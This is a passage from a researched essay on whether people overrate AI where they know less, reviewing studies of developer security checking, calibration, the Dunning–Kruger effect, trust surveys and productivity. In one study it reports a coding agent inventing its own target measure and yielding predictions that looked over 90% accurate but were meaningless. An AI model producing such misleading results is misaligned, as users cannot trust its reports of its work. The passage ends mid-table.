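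Mousavi and colleagues found an even more extreme case when they gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one to do with Copilot and the other without. One task was to set up a secure connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. On the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. Developers with more programming experience, and those who had used the same Google software before, were also more likely to succeed.

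But none of the developers produced a fully secure solution to either task, even though they knew that the researchers would assess security. This was true whatever their background and whether or not they used Copilot. On the connection task, every program worked, but none checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker with a certificate for a different server could have intercepted the traffic.

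So experience helped with errors that show when the program runs, but had no detectable effect on those that do not. This does not prove that skill is useless for finding security flaws, because when everyone misses the same flaw, comparing more and less skilled people cannot show whether skill helps. A specialist in secure connections would surely have known about the missing check, but Mousavi and colleagues recruited general Java developers and did not require security knowledge.

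### Knowing about a flaw and noticing it

Only two of those 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot, and both had rated their familiarity with the subject as high or very high. One told Copilot to act as a security expert. Its first answer still contained all three mistakes the researchers were looking for in the connection task, including code that accepted any certificate. When the developer asked it to double-check, Copilot corrected the certificate mistake. The other developer asked for a security review of working code, received several sensible recommendations and finished the task without acting on them.

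Any study that grades finished code would count the second developer's program as insecure, even though the developer had been told what was wrong with it. Such a study can therefore underestimate a person's detection rate, or overestimate it when a program lacks a flaw only because the AI never introduced it.

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professional developers work with Gemini. None of them mentioned security in their first request to the AI, even though they had just discussed it in an interview. Only two later caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned. One saw immediately that the AI's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could pose as another user. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained and learned of a kind of attack they had not considered.

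Those two had worked for two and three years. The four most experienced participants, with four or five years each, caught no such errors. In the interviews, the more experienced developers had tended to name types of security flaw more precisely, so they had the knowledge but did not use it. Fourteen people with one to five years' experience are too few, and too alike, to show that experience makes no difference. Someone with twenty years in the profession might behave differently. The session in which the AI itself gave the warning also poses a problem for Premise 2, because a user who asks the right question can discover an error without knowing enough to recognise it themselves.

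Knowing which question to ask may depend on skill. *Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* (2026) compares people with high security expertise to people with medium or low expertise. Nearly everyone in both groups had ChatGPT write a specific protection, but the more expert group more often used it to check whether their code was secure.

Believing that an AI wrote code does not seem to make experienced people examine it more thoroughly. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners, with seven years' experience on average, as they reviewed four Python files. The researchers had labelled some passages as AI-generated, though people had written all of the code. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex. But the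 distance their eyes jumped between points, which is shorter when people read closely, stayed about the same. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not count how many the reviewers found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped them find more.

The way code is presented also seems to influence skilled programmers, even though they could judge the code itself. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave programmers AI-written JavaScript with or without explanatory comments and measured how closely the programmers' own solutions then resembled it. The comments affected how much of the AI's code programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise.

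### Which knowledge counts

If general experience is only loosely related to the security of the finished code, more specific knowledge might matter more. The shop example makes this plausible, since general programming doesn't teach someone to weight an average. The experimental evidence is less clear. Jost and colleagues found no benefit from security experience. Developers who had some scored 1.95 on average and those who had none scored 2.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they counted anyone who had taken a security course as experienced, and a course may not have covered any of the five weaknesses.

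They could not separate knowledge of Python from general experience either, because the developers who had programmed longest had usually used Python longest. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, developers who had previously used the same software for secure connections were somewhat less likely to allow outdated versions of the security protocol, but this could have been chance. None of these experiments tested knowledge of a codebase, because the code was always new to the participants. The best reason to think such knowledge matters is still the test by Cognition, in which maintainers set criteria for their own projects that an outsider could not have guessed.

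None of these studies gave the same faulty AI code to programmers with different kinds of knowledge and counted the faults each one missed. Together, they support Premise 2 most strongly for people who cannot read the code or can barely follow it. The support is weaker among working programmers, and the more skilled ones are hardly any better than the less skilled at finding some security flaws.

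The worked example therefore overstated how many errors the expert would catch. Suppose that 10 of the AI's 20 errors are security flaws that neither user notices, and that the detection rates of 80% and 20% apply only to the other 10. The expert now catches 8 errors and believes that 92 of the 100 outputs were correct, while the novice catches 2 and believes that 98 were. The difference between their ratings falls from 12 points to 6, but the expert accepts 12 errors instead of 4. Flaws that both groups miss raise both groups' ratings of the AI, so experts and novices can rate it similarly even when both ratings are far too high.

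## How well people judge their own checking

Under Premise 3, users make too little allowance, or none, for the errors they miss. To make the right allowance, they would need to know what share of the errors they catch.

In the original worked example, 20 of the AI's 100 outputs are wrong and the novice notices 4 of them. If he knew that his detection rate was 20%, he could divide 4 by 0.2 and correctly conclude that there were about 20 errors. If he believed that he caught 80% of errors, as the expert does, he would conclude that there were only 5. In general, if there are no false alarms, a user who notices errors in a share *n* of outputs and believes that their detection rate is *b* should estimate the AI's accuracy as

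1 − n/b

A user can therefore miss most errors and still rate the AI correctly, as long as they know how many they tend to miss.

This works only with many outputs. In ten outputs, the novice has a 66% chance of noticing no errors, and dividing zero by 0.2 still gives an estimate of zero. He would then have to recognise that noticing no errors means very little and rely on other evidence, such as how the AI performs in a field he knows.

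### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Suppose a programmer reviews 100 AI-written functions and decides whether each is correct. She is 90% sure of 50 of her verdicts and 60% sure of the other 50. If 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are right, she is perfectly calibrated. If only 40 and 25 are right, she is overconfident by ten percentage points in both groups.

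A second reviewer who is 75% sure of each of 100 verdicts, and gets 75 right, is also perfectly calibrated. But his confidence doesn't help him choose which verdicts to recheck, because it is the same for all of them. The first reviewer, when perfectly calibrated, also makes 25 mistakes, but 20 of them are among the verdicts she was less sure of, so she can recheck those first. Psychologists call this ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones *metacognitive sensitivity*. People can rate an AI correctly overall without it, but they need it to find particular errors.

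### The Dunning–Kruger effect

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning made the best-known claim about self-assessment, that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. On their logical reasoning test, the lowest-scoring quarter of students averaged about the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 68th. The top quarter underestimated their standing, though by less. Kruger and Dunning explained the overestimates by arguing that people need the same knowledge to judge their work as to do it. Someone who doesn't know a grammar rule will break it and see nothing wrong with the sentence. This is the reasoning behind Premise 2, applied to a person's own work.

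Much of the pattern would appear even if everyone had equal insight into their own performance. Test scores depend partly on luck, and many of the people with the lowest scores were unlucky. If they judge their ability fairly, they will guess a higher score than they got, which is an example of regression to the mean. People also have only a vague idea of how they did and tend to assume that they are better than average. Suppose that everyone who takes a 20-question test guesses that they got 12 right. Someone who got 6 has overestimated by 6, someone who got 11 by 1, and someone who got 16 has underestimated by 4. The ends of the scale also matter, because a person who scores zero can only overestimate (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022, *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*).

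McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, removed regression to the mean by measuring skill and overestimation on separate questions. They gave 151 students and graduates 48 puzzles to measure their skill, then 90 more with a confidence rating after each answer. The less skilled still overestimated their scores more, and they were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But they were less confident on average than the better performers. McIntosh and colleagues found that the overestimation came from low scores and not from poor insight, much as in the example where everyone guesses 12.

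Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, concluded instead that low scorers more often misjudge whether their answers are right. They repeated Kruger and Dunning's grammar and logic tests with about 3,500 people each and compared two mathematical models of how people estimate their scores. One model assumed that everyone is equally likely to misjudge an answer, and the other that low scorers do so more often. The second model fitted both tests better, although it reduced the squared error by less than 2%. In its best fit for the logic test, the chance of misjudging an answer fell from 50% for someone with the lowest possible score to 35% for someone with a perfect score.

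Both teams found that less skilled people are worse at telling which of their answers are right, but disagree about whether this is why such people overestimate themselves. These findings only partly support Premise 3. The weaker participants in McIntosh and colleagues' study did lower their confidence, as people who allow for their ignorance should, but not enough to make their estimates of their total scores as accurate as other participants' estimates.

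### Judging answers reached with AI

These experiments asked people to judge their own answers. A user who checks AI output is judging work they didn't produce, and may already have a strong opinion of the AI that produced it.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning questions from the entrance test for American law schools. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per question. On average, they got 13.0 questions right but thought they had got 16.5 right. People who took Jansen and colleagues' logic test without AI averaged 9.5.

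They also overrated the AI. They estimated that it would have answered about 18 of the 20 questions correctly on its own, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. A few participants seem to have entered impossible numbers above 20, which distorts the average. But in two groups, 81 people in all, whose answers show no sign of this, the average estimate rose from 16.4 before the test to 17.8 afterwards, even though they had seen the AI get probably about a third of the questions wrong. Premise 3 predicts this of people who miss errors and don't allow for them.

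Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which answers they should recheck. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same participant, the right answer had the higher confidence about 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Fernandes and colleagues' second study suggests that AI does not cause this. The researchers promised 452 people a bonus for estimating their scores accurately, and had only about half of them use AI. Those with AI got 13.3 questions right and thought they had got 17.1. Those without it got 9.7 right and thought they had got 13.6. Both groups overestimated by nearly four questions, and both were about equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. So AI improved people's answers without making them better or worse at judging those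 answers. Experienced programmers also misjudged AI's effect on their work in a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, thinking it had made them faster when it had made them slower.

In both studies, participants who reported a better technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more and did no better on the questions. The correlation was only about 0.2, and people who overrate their reasoning may also overrate their knowledge of AI. But there is no obvious reason why understanding AI would help someone judge a logic question. Similarly, the backend programmer could know exactly how a language model works and still not notice that the grey text on her checkout page is too pale.

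Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI. Low scorers still overestimated more than high scorers, but the researchers used a statistical model to attribute this to a bias everyone shared. Most people's scores with AI were close together, so there was less difference in performance to explain. The study ranked AI users by their scores with AI rather than their solo ability, so it cannot show whether weaker reasoners overrated the AI more than stronger ones.

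GPT-4o is now an old model. The best models of late 2026 would presumably answer nearly all these questions correctly, so a user who still guessed 17 out of 20 would be underestimating the result. People also underestimate themselves on some tests. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. Whether or not they had worked with AI, they got between half a question and one question more than they had predicted. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, so a user may overestimate the AI's hardest work and underestimate its easiest.

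### Confidence and the decision to check

Confidence also seems to affect whether people check at all. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly. The participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. They also rated three kinds of confidence for each task on a five-point scale.

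| One extra point of confidence in | Change in the odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | Down by about 50% |
| Their own ability to do it without AI | Up by about 30% |
| Their own ability to evaluate the AI's output | Up by about 36% |

This suggests that users check AI output least when they trust the AI most and themselves least, as is often the case in an unfamiliar field. But the survey relied on self-reports and did not establish whether people's confidence was justified. They may have been right to check less if the AI was reliable at those tasks. Someone who thinks critically about an output may still miss its errors.

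Participants' written accounts of their work are more relevant to Premise 3. Fifty-eight described obstacles to inspecting the AI's answers, such as not knowing enough about the subject. One said it was hard to tell whether the AI was right about unfamiliar topics, such as translation and maths problems. These users knew they could be missing errors. Yet some participants who doubted their abilities, for example at writing legal letters, accepted the AI's output by default.

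People can accept an output while doubting that it is correct. Someone who cannot write a legal letter may reasonably send the AI's version while thinking it has a one-in-four chance of containing a serious mistake. That person has allowed for the possibility of error, which people fail to do according to Premise 3. Lee and colleagues did not ask participants how likely they thought each output was to be wrong, so their survey cannot show how many users reason this way.

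### Knowing whether you have understood the code

Reviewing code requires programmers to judge their own understanding as well as the code. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), Diomidis Spinellis points out that programming without AI checked this understanding automatically, because programmers who didn't understand unfamiliar code usually couldn't change it successfully. When an AI writes a change that passes the project's automated tests, a reviewer can approve it while mistakenly believing they understand it.

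According to Spinellis, reviewers have to keep track of what they already know, how well they understand the change, and whether something has confused them. They also judge more specific things, such as how likely the code is to be correct and whether they will remember the change when they discuss the design later. The backend programmer, for instance, should ask whether she knows the CSS rules on her checkout page and how sure she is that the menu works for everyone. If the code is short and tidy, she may assume she understands it because it is easy to read.

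People overestimate how well they can explain things more than they overestimate their knowledge of facts or procedures. In experiments that Spinellis cites, students thought they understood devices such as can openers and photocopiers much better than they did. He suggests that this illusion could extend to algorithms and program structure. That is plausible, but the experiments did not involve code.

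Spinellis also cites the Dunning–Kruger effect as a reason junior programmers are more likely to accept faulty AI code. The statistical critique weakens the claim that juniors are unusually unaware of their own limits. But his conclusion depends only on less skilled people being worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which both McIntosh's and Jansen's teams support.

### Why AI gives so little warning

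A human colleague who is out of their depth often shows it. They may take longer than usual, ask a lot of questions or admit that they have never used the payment system. An AI can write a faulty function as quickly and neatly as a correct one. According to Spinellis, this is because language models produce likely continuations of a text, so even their faulty code tends to look plausible. He also argues that reviewers can often spot a human programmer's mistake because they think differently from its author, which helps less when the code has no visible slip. He offers no measurements to show that AI's mistakes are harder to find.

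When AI does the work, users also lose the warning they would have got from struggling with it themselves. Someone who struggles all afternoon to write a database query learns that they don't understand databases very well. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that instant, fluent answers weaken such signs of difficulty, which normally prompt people to check, and that this particularly affects novices.

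An AI could make up for this by stating how confident it is, but only if its confidence is well calibrated. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested models' calibration with multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Each model gave a confidence score with every answer, and the researchers measured overconfidence as its average confidence minus its share of correct answers. The models also compared pairs of questions and chose the one they were more confident of answering. By both measures, overconfidence was greatest in languages where the models did badly, typically rare ones such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript, the models were better calibrated or underconfident.

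The same statistical critique applies here. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence, and is right 88% of the time in Python but 60% of the time in COBOL. It will be overconfident by 2 points in Python and 30 in COBOL simply because its confidence never changes. The researchers accept that the effect may be purely statistical. They also describe it as much weaker when the models had to write code. One of their analyses is hard to reconcile with the main result, because the gap between the two measures of confidence was larger in languages where the models did well.

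The cause of a model's overconfidence makes little difference to the user. A programmer who has learned from using a model for Python that its confident answers are usually right will trust its answers about COBOL too much.

The study tested GPT-4o, o1, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 and Phi-4. It included none of the leading models of late 2026, so its results may not apply to them. Newer models differ widely in how often they guess on Artificial Analysis's factual questions, but even a model that rarely guesses on those may be overconfident about code in a rare programming language.

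If the pattern does persist, many users will find it hard to correct. A Python programmer who doubts an answer can usually find documentation, published examples and a colleague who knows the language. A Ceylon programmer has far fewer of these, and may have turned to AI for that reason. A bank's veteran COBOL programmer could still recognise the model's mistakes, but the newcomer who takes over the code when the veteran retires probably could not.

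## Whether people rate AI more highly where they know less

If people overrate AI most in the fields they know least, their confidence in it should fall as their skill rises. In the worked example, the novice believed 96% of the AI's outputs were correct, and the expert believed 84% were. Surveys of real programmers do not consistently show such a difference.

### Researchers who write code

The most informative survey covers scientists who program for their research. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts written in the summer of 2025 by researchers, most of them at American universities. Each participant described one recent programming task they had used AI for, such as merging two data sets or fixing an error, and how they had decided whether the output was acceptable. They also rated three kinds of confidence from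 1 to 5.

| Confidence in | Correlation with programming experience |
|---|---|
| Doing the task without AI | 0.28 |
| Evaluating the AI's output | 0.17 |
| The AI's ability to do the task | −0.01 |

(The researchers measured experience on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from one year to three counts for as much as a rise from nine years to nineteen.)

More experienced participants were more confident that they could do the task alone and slightly more confident that they could judge the AI's output. Confidence in the AI itself did not vary with experience. As a result, participants with less than about 3.7 years' experience tended to rate the AI above themselves, and those with more tended to do the opposite.

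This contradicts the simple claim that less skilled people think more highly of AI. It supports the weaker claim that they think more highly of AI than of themselves, which can be true without any hidden errors. Suppose both users in the worked example knew the AI was right 80% of the time. The novice, who succeeds 30% of the time alone, would rate it above himself, and the expert, who succeeds 90% of the time alone, would rate it below herself.

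People's confidence that they can do a task alone is a better measure of their skill at it than their years of programming, although they can misjudge their own ability. This confidence was almost unrelated to their confidence in the AI, with a correlation of 0.02. If people overrate AI where they know least, those who doubted that they could do the task alone should have had the most confidence in the AI.

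However, the way participants chose their tasks could have hidden a real difference. They could describe only tasks for which they had used AI, and O'Brien and colleagues did not ask these questions of people who had never tried it or had stopped using it. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, people rarely use a tool for work they don't trust it to do.

Suppose an expert would rate AI at 4 out of 5 for three of her ten tasks and at 2 for the other seven, an average of 2.6. A novice would rate it at 4 for eight of his ten tasks and at 2 for the other two, an average of 3.6. If both use AI only for the tasks where they rate it at 4, they can describe only those tasks, and the survey will find no difference between them. The survey will also miss cases in which self-confidence is high and confidence in AI is low, because someone who could easily do a task and expects AI to do it badly will do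 it without AI.

Differences in output could also hide an effect of expertise on ratings. Anthropic's data on coding sessions suggest that experienced programmers get fewer errors from AI. They may therefore rate it no lower than others do, even if they notice a larger share of its errors.

There was little sign that experienced participants used AI for different kinds of work. The share who described each of the five most common uses, such as making charts or preparing data, did not vary significantly with experience. This is weak evidence against the explanation that experienced participants ask AI harder questions, because a category like "visualisation" covers tasks from changing the colour of a bar to designing a new kind of diagram.

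### Confidence in one's own checking

Most participants checked the AI's output informally. About 53% said they had run the code and 19% said they had read it, while only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned asking another person. Experienced and inexperienced participants reported similar kinds and numbers of checks. This is compatible with Premise 2, since one person can recognise far more mistakes than another when reading the same code.

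Participants' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to which checks they reported or how many. Their confidence was higher if they felt more able to do the task alone (correlation of 0.30) or had more confidence in the AI (0.33).

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that trust in the AI may partly take the place of checking. If so, excessive trust would be hard to correct, because users who trusted the AI would also tend to overestimate how often they catch its errors. They would then take finding no errors as good evidence that there were none.

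But the accounts are only a rough record of what people did. Someone who wrote that they ran the code may also have compared the results with known values. And some tasks may be easy both for AI to do and for people to check, which would produce the same correlation even if everyone's confidence was justified.

Participants were most confident when evaluating charts and least confident when evaluating bug fixes. One called a chart "literally visually validated". Looking at a chart is enough to check a change of colour or line thickness, but the chart can look right even if the AI dropped half the data before drawing it.

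### Surveys of professional developers

The best-known evidence that experience makes people more sceptical is Stack Overflow's annual survey. The 2025 survey received more than 49,000 responses, and 46% of developers said they did not trust the accuracy of AI output (Stack Overflow, 2025). The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that distrust was greater among more experienced developers, with 20% of veterans "highly" distrusting AI. Only 3% of veterans highly trusted it, the same share as among all developers. Experience therefore seems to have increased strong distrust without reducing strong trust, which was already rare.

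In the same survey, however, 61% of professional developers were positive about AI tools in general, compared with 53% of beginners. Beginners may worry that AI will keep them from learning or take the jobs they are training for. Either worry would lower their opinion of AI without affecting how accurate they think it is.

Trust also varied widely by country. In India, 56% of developers trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 22% in Germany. If developers in high-trust countries also tend to be younger, some of the apparent effect of experience is due to differences between countries. The respondents are also not a random sample. According to Our World in Data, anyone can take part, and Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Developers who have stopped visiting the site because they now ask an AI are probably less likely to respond.

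Stack Overflow (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, up from 31% in 2025, but these totals cannot be compared because the question changed. The 2025 question was about the accuracy of AI output, and developers could answer that they distrusted it. The 2026 question was about how much they trusted AI output as part of their workflow, and four of the six possible answers began with "I trust it".

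In 2026, 48% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", the most popular answer. A developer who thinks AI is often wrong could have expressed distrust in 2025 and picked this answer in 2026 without changing their mind. Only 7% said they trusted AI for many tasks including important work decisions, while 12% did not trust it for most work tasks.

Even the 2025 figure is uncertain. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that 29% of respondents trusted AI's accuracy, while ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) quotes both 29% and 33% from Stack Overflow's material.

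If developers trust AI most when they can easily verify its output, they should trust it most in the fields they know, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. But people may overestimate how much they can verify. The backend programmer could look at her checkout page, press every button and conclude that she had verified it without noticing its faults.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in familiar areas, while 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. This may be because they prefer to use AI where they can catch its mistakes. However, most developers spend most of their time in familiar areas, so they would often use AI there even if they trusted it more elsewhere.

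Other surveys of developers have found that experience has little effect. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked code reviewers how much they initially trusted code changes made by humans and by AI. About 65% trusted the AI's changes less and 11% trusted them more. Neither software development experience nor code review experience significantly predicted who would trust the AI's changes less.

How much people use AI may affect their ratings of it as much as their skill does. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), heavier users of coding agents trusted them somewhat more and were more inclined to trust the agent over themselves. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 71% of daily users had a favourable view of AI, compared with 62% of all respondents. Use may increase trust, or the reverse. Either way, if juniors and seniors use AI to different extents, a comparison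 of their ratings will partly reflect that difference in use.

### Ratings of usefulness

Some studies that seem to support the claim measure how useful people find AI, which can differ from how accurate they think it is. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *"My productivity is boosted, but ..."*, read 361 user reviews of AI coding assistants. Of the 15 reviewers they identified as junior developers, 14 called the assistant helpful. Of the five they identified as experienced, two said it was of limited value, and one of these advised against it for anyone "who really knows how to code".

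These are only 20 people, and they chose what to reveal about themselves. Beginners who are delighted to have built something may be more likely to mention their skill level than experienced developers who are equally pleased. The beginners may also have been right to rate AI highly, since it helps people more when they can do less alone. One wrote that the assistant was helping a lot to build a project, which can be true even if the project contains errors the reviewer has not noticed.

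*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) asked 48 people to rate 26 statements about programming, such as "I find and fix bugs in code" and "I have control over the code design and architecture", once for working with AI and once for working without it. On a five-point scale, people with at least five years' experience gave programming with AI an average score 0.64 points lower than programming without it. For those with less experience, the difference was only 0.10 points.

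Experienced programmers therefore see a greater contrast between programming with and without AI, but this is weak evidence of how accurate they think AI is. Many of the statements describe activities, such as stepping through code with a debugger, that programmers may be glad to do less. About half of the gap between the groups arose because experienced programmers gave higher scores to programming without AI. Most of the less experienced group had programmed without AI for two years or less, so they had little basis for comparison.

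One study offers some support for the claim. Rani, Munnangi and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Students' Usage and Perceptions of GitHub Copilot in Open-Source Projects*, surveyed 179 students who had used Copilot to add a feature to an existing program. More proficient programmers tended to have moderate faith in Copilot, while those with only some proficiency had slightly more. But the researchers tested many such relationships, so a few could have appeared by chance. They also did not assess the students' work, so they could not tell whose faith was justified.

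### Knowing about AI and knowing the field

Tully and colleagues reported in 2025, from seven studies, that people who know less about AI are more enthusiastic about it. They argued that AI seems more magical to people who do not understand it. In one study, 401 people took a test of their knowledge of AI and said how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months. People with lower scores tended to use the tools more.

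*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the data from that study and found that the pattern depended on the tool. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the test had about 32% lower odds of having used each of the less familiar tools, such as image generators and health apps. There was no significant difference for writing assistants such as ChatGPT, which are the closest of the five tools to a coding assistant. When Inouzhe Valdes adjusted for the same factors as the original paper, people with higher scores used writing assistants less often, so the evidence of a link for those tools is weak and depends on the adjustment.

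Even a strong result would not settle whether people overrate AI in unfamiliar fields, because knowing about AI is different from knowing the work it does, and people can try a tool without believing its output is correct.

Ignorance of AI doesn't always make people optimistic about it, either. Mali and colleagues also heard from nine people who had never programmed with AI and expected it to be much worse than users found it. For finding and fixing bugs, the nine non-users scored programming with AI 1.78 points lower than programming without it, while users scored the two almost equally. The non-users may have avoided AI because they already had a low opinion of it.

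### One person in several fields

Nearly all these studies compare different people, but the claim is about how one person rates AI in different fields, and the two comparisons can produce different results.

Suppose everyone rates AI ten points higher in unfamiliar fields than in their own. Experienced programmers give better instructions and get better output, so they rate AI at 80% in their own speciality and 90% elsewhere. Beginners get worse output, so they rate it at 70% in a subject they know well and 80% in programming. In a survey about their current programming work, both groups will give a rating of 80%, so the survey won't detect the effect even though everyone is subject to it.

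The opposite mistake is also possible. If younger people are keener on new technology, juniors will rate AI more highly than seniors even if nobody's rating depends on the field.

General attitudes do seem to influence how people feel about work done with AI. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists the same coding agent and the same data science task, which was to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left. When the researchers simply gave the agent the task, it made up a measure of leaving and then predicted that measure from the same information it had used to create it, so the predictions appeared to be at least 90% accurate but were meaningless.

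Of the 15 participants who produced a working model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. Those who trusted AI more were more confident and more satisfied, but their work was no better. The study had only 20 participants, so Ma and colleagues treat their findings as ideas for further research. Still, if people who trust AI more are more satisfied with equally good work, researchers comparing people can mistake a difference in attitude for a difference in skill.

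Asking each person to rate AI in several fields would avoid this problem, but very little research does this. The closest evidence comes from METR's trial of experienced developers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The developers said AI was particularly helpful on unfamiliar tasks and much less helpful on tasks where they were experts. These comments about helpfulness may well have been correct, since the researchers found moderate evidence that AI slowed the developers down more on tasks they could do largely from memory.

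Several experienced programmers in *Echoes of AI* (2025) who were fairly new to Java and Spring Boot, a toolkit for building Java applications, also appreciated AI's help in getting up to speed. One scientist in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues knew the statistical language SAS but had to work in R because nobody else in the research group used SAS. Everything took longer in R, so the scientist turned to AI.

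These people were experts in one area and novices in another, like the backend programmer with her checkout page. They valued AI more where they knew less, as the claim predicts, but their comments do not show that they thought it made fewer mistakes there. A person can appreciate the time AI saves in an unfamiliar language and still be suspicious of the code.

Data for a better test may already exist. Participants in Lee and colleagues' survey of AI use at work described about three tasks each, and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI for every task. Comparing each person's tasks would show whether people are more confident in AI on tasks where they are less confident in themselves. It would not show whether their confidence in the AI was justified, because the researchers did not check its output.

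## Whether less skilled programmers gain more from AI

The scientist who knew SAS but had to work in R may have been right to value AI more in R. In the worked example, the novice was right to find AI more useful than the expert did, because he gained far more from it. To test this explanation on real programmers, researchers would have to count how many more tasks each person gets right with AI than without it. Most instead measure how long the work takes or how much code people produce.

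Those measures can overstate how much less skilled programmers gain, because they can include programs with errors the programmer missed. Suppose AI raises a novice's output from 10 programs a month to 20, and an expert's from 20 to 25. The novice gains more programs, but if eight of his extra programs contain errors he missed and none of the expert's do, he gains two sound programs and she gains five. Missing those errors would raise both his opinion of AI and his measured productivity.

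### Code completion

In an early experiment, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a basic web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, which at that time only completed code, finished in less than half the time of those without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* lists this among the experiments in which AI helped less experienced people most, but argues that the task was unlike most software work and probably resembled much of the model's training data. Participants could also see the tests their program had to pass, so they did not have to find the program's errors on their own.

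*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023 with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs. Each company chose at random which developers would get Copilot first. Many of those developers never tried it, so the researchers estimated its effect on the ones who took it up because of the offer. These developers completed 26% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project, usually reviewed by a colleague) a week. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%.

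Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. Cui and colleagues split its developers into halves in three ways.

| Developers split by | Extra pull requests, lower half | Extra pull requests, upper half | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the company | 39% | 13% | 0.21 |
| Seniority of their job | 40% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Output before the experiment | 33% | 24% | 0.65 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if Copilot helped both halves equally. None of the differences is statistically significant. The lower half also gained more on two other measures of activity, but these cover the same people in the same weeks, so they add little evidence.

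None of the three splits measures skill well. The median time at Microsoft was between two and four years, and a programmer who had just arrived after twenty years elsewhere would count as short-tenure. Previous output is probably the closest to a measure of ability to program without AI, and it shows the smallest difference. Long-tenure developers were more likely to stop using Copilot after trying it, so they may have gained less partly because they used it less.

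Cui and colleagues had some evidence on quality. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a change rose by about 10%, while at Accenture the share of successful builds fell by about 17%. (A build turns source code into a program that can run.) They compared only one of these measures by experience, build success at Microsoft, and it hardly differed between the groups. But code with a serious security flaw can still build, so we can't tell from this whether juniors' extra pull requests contained more undetected errors than seniors' did.

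Less experienced programmers also use AI for more of their code. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. In 2024 AI wrote about 41% of the functions by Americans new to the site and 28% of those by the most experienced users. Other things being equal, the researchers expect this to narrow the productivity gap between junior and senior programmers.

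Programmers who use AI more do not necessarily gain more from it. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that a developer who has AI write 30% of their functions makes 2.4% more commits (saved changes) per quarter. If that effect grew in proportion to use and were the same for everyone, newcomers would gain about 3.3% and veterans about 2.2%. But 2.4% is an average over all developers, and newcomers could use AI more than veterans yet gain less if they spent longer repairing its mistakes.

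Daniotti and colleagues also found that developers who used more AI tried more libraries (packages of ready-made code for particular purposes). This fits the idea that AI is especially useful to experienced people working outside their speciality. A backend programmer can now add a charting library to her page in an afternoon, but the commits don't show whether the charts are right.

### How much of the extra code becomes software

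*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is a much larger study and covers coding agents as well as code completion. It followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. It divided the adopters into four groups by how many commits they had been making before adoption.

| Tool | Increase in weekly commits, least active quarter | Increase in weekly commits, most active quarter |
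|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 85% | 21% |
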